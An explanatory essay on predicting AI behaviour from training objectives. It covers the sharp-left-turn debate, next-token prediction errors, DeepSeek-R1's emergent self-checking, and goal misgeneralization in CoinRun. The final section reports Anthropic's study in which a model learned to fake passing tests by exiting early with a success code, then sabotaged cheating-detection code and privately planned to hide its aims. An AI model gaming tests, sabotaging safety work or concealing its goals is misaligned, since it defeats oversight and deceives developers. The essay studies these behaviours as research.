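Some researchers think these differences make human evolution a poor guide to AI. Much of the debate concerns a scenario called the sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead in many fields at once and the methods for keeping it safe stop working. People who expect this often point out that human abilities grew enormously in a short time by evolutionary standards, with little change to the brain.

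Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human leap had a specific cause that AI training lacks. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. Once people could teach their children, some of this learning survived. Even if only one part in 10,000 did, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

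AI developers put most of their compute into training one large model, rather than training millions of small ones and deleting them, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate. Pope accepts that progress could still become very fast if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data, but thinks forecasters should judge those possibilities on evidence from AI.

Pope makes a similar argument about goals. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people today pursue many things that don't help them reproduce. Pope compares ancient and modern humans to two separate training runs, because a modern brain learns in modern surroundings, not ancestral ones. On this view, the difference in their behaviour doesn't show that a trained system will abandon its objective when its circumstances change.

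Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that the human case must be some evidence about AI. If human abilities had grown gradually over millions of years, and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness, that would be reassuring, so the actual history should be at least slightly worrying. Mowshowitz adds that AI systems doing AI research would resemble people working out how to teach other people, which is the mechanism Pope credits for the leap in human abilities. Pope answered that the structure of evolution made this leap almost certain whether or not learning systems in general tend to leap, so it is not evidence that they do.

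This disagreement is about how likely the human leap would have been if learning systems had no such tendency. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that they have the tendency, and thinks it would have made the leap certain. If the leap had only a 10% chance without the tendency, then learning that it happened should raise the 50% to 91%. If it had a 90% chance without the tendency, the figure should rise only to 53%. Mowshowitz is probably right that the leap is some evidence for the tendency, but if Pope is right about what caused the leap, that evidence is very weak.

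Mowshowitz also cites the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who said that language models in 2023, unlike people, could not learn autonomously, but that future models probably would. If they do, a contrast based on how developers trained models in 2023 may not last.

Another version of the analogy concerns selection among finished AI systems. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition would act like natural selection and favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that developers choose which systems to keep, much as breeders choose among domestic animals, and may choose the obedient ones. They agree that systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous. On their account, predicting the result of selection requires knowing who is selecting and for what.

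### Predicting errors from next-token prediction

A more direct test is to start from a model's training objective and predict something new about its behaviour. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, did this for next-token prediction. They followed a kind of reasoning that works in biology. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds and have to find them months later, so they should have better spatial memory than related birds that store fewer seeds, and they do. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this approach computational-level analysis, which starts from the problem a system solves instead of from its parts.

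McCoy and colleagues predicted that a model would make more mistakes when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. They based this on Bayes' rule, which implies that

P(output given input) is proportional to P(input given output) × P(output)

The last term is the probability of the output as text, without considering the input. This term makes no difference if the model can determine exactly which output fits the input, but if there is slight uncertainty, the model will favour the more probable text.

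For example, suppose a model is decoding a message that ends "building a bridge of their owl". Its reading of the letters favours "owl" over "own" by nine to one, but "own" is 100 times as likely in that sentence. Multiplying these odds gives "own" a probability of about 92%. When McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 this sentence in code, it answered "own". They replaced one word in each of 100 sentences with a less likely one, and GPT-4 gave the more likely sentence more often than the correct one.

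The code was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary news sentences correctly. Accuracy fell to 13% when the researchers replaced some of the words with less likely ones and shuffled the order.

They also predicted that models would do better on tasks that are common on the web than on equally simple tasks that are rare. The table shows some of the GPT-4 results.

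| Task | Common or likely version | Accuracy | Rare or unlikely version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher (shift of 13) | Ordinary sentence | 51% | Shuffled, unlikely words | 13% |
| Put reversed words back in order | Ordinary sentence | 97% | Shuffled, unlikely words | 53% |
| Decode an ordinary sentence | Shift of 1 | 82% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Calculate a formula | 9/5 × x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | 7/5 × x + 31 | 0% |
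| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending order | 82% | Descending order | 80% |

Alphabetical order appears on web pages about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order appear about equally often. GPT-4's accuracy differed greatly between the two orders when it sorted words but hardly at all when it sorted numbers, so the difficulty of sorting backwards can't explain the difference for words.

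These predictions succeeded, but they required more than the training objective. McCoy and colleagues also had to estimate how common each task was in the training text, and predictions based on those estimates sometimes failed. A shift of 13 was by far the most common in their sample of web text, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The theory also predicted only the direction of each effect, not its size. GPT-4's accuracy at forming acronyms was 76% when the answer was a common word and 67% when it was a rare one, a much smaller drop than in the cipher test.

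### Whether reasoning models make the same errors

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in 2024, to work through a problem before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same group found that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The model also tended to write more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

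o1 performed much better on rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 3% for GPT-4, although it used far more tokens than it did for first letters. When the researchers made the sorting task harder, a difference in accuracy between the common and rare versions reappeared.

McCoy and colleagues think these results support their approach, because o1 was trained with both next-token prediction and reinforcement learning. But they had said at the start that o1 might or might not show the old pattern, so this was a less demanding test than the first.

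A prompt can also get a model to reason by asking for its steps. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested this on all 25 possible shifts and found that it improved decoding significantly but left it far from perfect. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) later used the most likely words from that test. With a simple step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o decoded 80% of them and the reasoning model o3-mini decoded 94% to 98%, depending on how much it reasoned. Rare shifts were therefore no longer a serious obstacle, though this test left out unlikely answers.

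The training objective predicted which tasks would be harder, but not how long they would stay hard. Accuracy could also be a misleading measure of o3-mini's ability. With a different prompt, the model's accuracy at the highest reasoning setting fell from 98% to 25%, largely because it put its answers in the wrong format.

### Self-checking from a reward for correct answers

McCoy and colleagues used a training objective to predict errors in existing models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using an objective to produce a behaviour in a new model. The company made this model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model, without first training it on examples of good reasoning.

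The prompt told the model to reason before answering. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning and answer in the right format. It did not reward long reasoning or checking.

Training repeated the following steps 10,400 times:

1. Take 32 questions, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and have the model write 16 answers to each.
2. Score every answer with automatic checks.
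3. Compare each score with the average for that question, and divide the difference by the standard deviation of the 16 scores.
4. Adjust the model to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

If four of the 16 answers are correct, and all have the right format, each correct one gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, none scores higher than the others and the model learns nothing from that question. The model can therefore learn from a question only if it already answers it correctly occasionally. A similar problem arose with digital organisms. When researchers rewarded only the hardest logical operation, none of the 50 populations evolved it.

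DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. The model also wrote much longer reasoning, tried alternative approaches and reviewed its earlier steps. Words associated with checking, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent.

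The reward can explain why the model checks its work, since checking catches mistakes and so leads to more correct answers. The timing is harder to explain from the reward. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, and both accuracy and length jumped. No one could have predicted that jump from the reward alone, though they might have expected it if they also knew the training schedule.

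The reward also sometimes led the model to mix English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, which stopped the mixing but slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek also rewarded answers that a second model rated as helpful, but in one run the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

### Whether reinforcement learning created the behaviour

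DeepSeek presented self-checking as something DeepSeek-R1-Zero had developed through reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics questions to the pre-trained model that DeepSeek had started from. They found that it already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". DeepSeek-R1-Zero did this more often, but answers that contained self-checking were not necessarily more accurate.

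Liu and colleagues also found that the algorithm could account for some of the extra length. It divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the number of tokens in the answer, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty that a token in a 100-token wrong answer gets. This favours long wrong answers over short ones. When they removed the division, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer. The length of a model's reasoning therefore depends on details of the algorithm as well as on the reward.

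Their comparison of base models shows how easy it is to overestimate what the reward contributed. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38% on five mathematics tests when given only the question, but 0% with DeepSeek's prompt. Reinforcement learning that starts from an unsuitable prompt can produce a large gain simply by restoring an ability the model already had.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning lets models solve problems that the base model cannot. They gave each model many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The table uses two invented problems to show how this scoring method can change a comparison between models.

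| Model | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average solved in 1 attempt | Average solved in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The real models followed this pattern. Reinforcement learning helped when models had one attempt, but base models caught up and then did better when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than the trained version after 128 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning on the hardest problems in an easier test. The base model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25 it solved.

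Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as practised at the time, mostly made existing lines of reasoning more likely, while training on a stronger model's answers could add new ones. The result for reinforcement learning may depend on the method. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a planned sequence of tasks can take a model beyond the reasoning of its base model.

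If Yue and colleagues are right about reinforcement learning, its results are easier to forecast. A developer could give the base model hundreds of attempts at each problem, as Hu and colleagues did with small models. The problems it occasionally solves are the ones that reinforcement learning might make it solve reliably.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive comparison of base models, measured how often models wrote one word, "wait", before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table shows five of its cases.

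| Base model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11% | 91% | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17% | 76% | under 0.01 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71% | 79% | under 0.01 | 0.29 |
| MiMo-7B | 66% | 76% | 4.95 | 6.62 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 52% | 85% | 5.07 | 12.68 |

The word "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of 18 runs from base models that lacked it. The exception was Qwen3-4B, though the same training recipe left the word rare in a larger model from its family. Accuracy still rose by a median of 42.9 points across the 18 runs, although unsuitable prompts inflated some of these gains, as with the first row.

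Kou and colleagues traced the use of the word to the training text. OLMo-3 almost never used it after the main stage of pre-training, but used it about four times per 1,000 tokens after a later stage whose data included examples of step-by-step reasoning. Thirteen of 14 models that developers had fine-tuned on such examples began using the word, though their base models had not used it.

These results show that the same kind of reward can make a habit much more common in one base model and leave it absent in another. Predicting how a model will reason after reinforcement learning therefore requires examining the base model as well as the reward. DeepSeek's base model already wrote "wait" occasionally, which makes it more like OLMo-3 than like most of the Qwen models. The results don't show where checking itself comes from, because a model can check its work without writing "wait".

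### An agent that learned the wrong goal

Different goals can lead to the same score, even when the reward and starting point are fixed. In 2022 Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game where a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The network earned a reward only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level.

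The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The character still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Heading for the coin and heading for the end had earned the same reward during training, so no one could have told from the reward which the network would learn.

However, someone who looked at the training levels could have noticed the ambiguity in advance and removed it. When the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the network made the mistake less often. They could therefore influence the network's behaviour without predicting which goal it would otherwise have learned.

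This experiment also avoids Pope's objection to the evolution analogy, because the researchers trained a network in one setting and tested the same network in another, with no further learning in between. It shows that trained networks can pursue the wrong goal when their surroundings change, whether or not the evolution analogy holds.

### When learning to cheat affects other behaviour

CoinRun's reward matched what the researchers wanted. Anthropic studied the effects of a flawed reward in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. The company gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where such cheating was possible. One way to cheat was to make a program exit early with a success code, so that the tests appeared to pass.

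The model learned to cheat, as one would expect from the reward. But it also began to misbehave in ways the reward had never covered. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. It also cooperated with malicious users and, in its private reasoning, planned to hide its real aims. After standard safety training on conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved on some agentic tasks.

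Anthropic then changed the model's instructions during reinforcement learning to tell it that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic's explanation is that the model had learned from its pre-training text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission to cheat weakened the association.

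Both versions of the training used the same flawed tasks and led to similar rates of cheating, so nobody could have predicted from the reward or the cheating rate how differently the two models would behave elsewhere. The result is more encouraging for control, because a sentence of instructions prevented most of the harm even though the reward was still flawed. The experiment doesn't show how often cheating would lead to wider misbehaviour in ordinary training, since Anthropic chose tasks that were easy to cheat on and supplied the tricks. Anthropic found the wider misbehaviour only because it tested for sabotage and deception, and nobody would have thought to run those tests from reading the reward alone.
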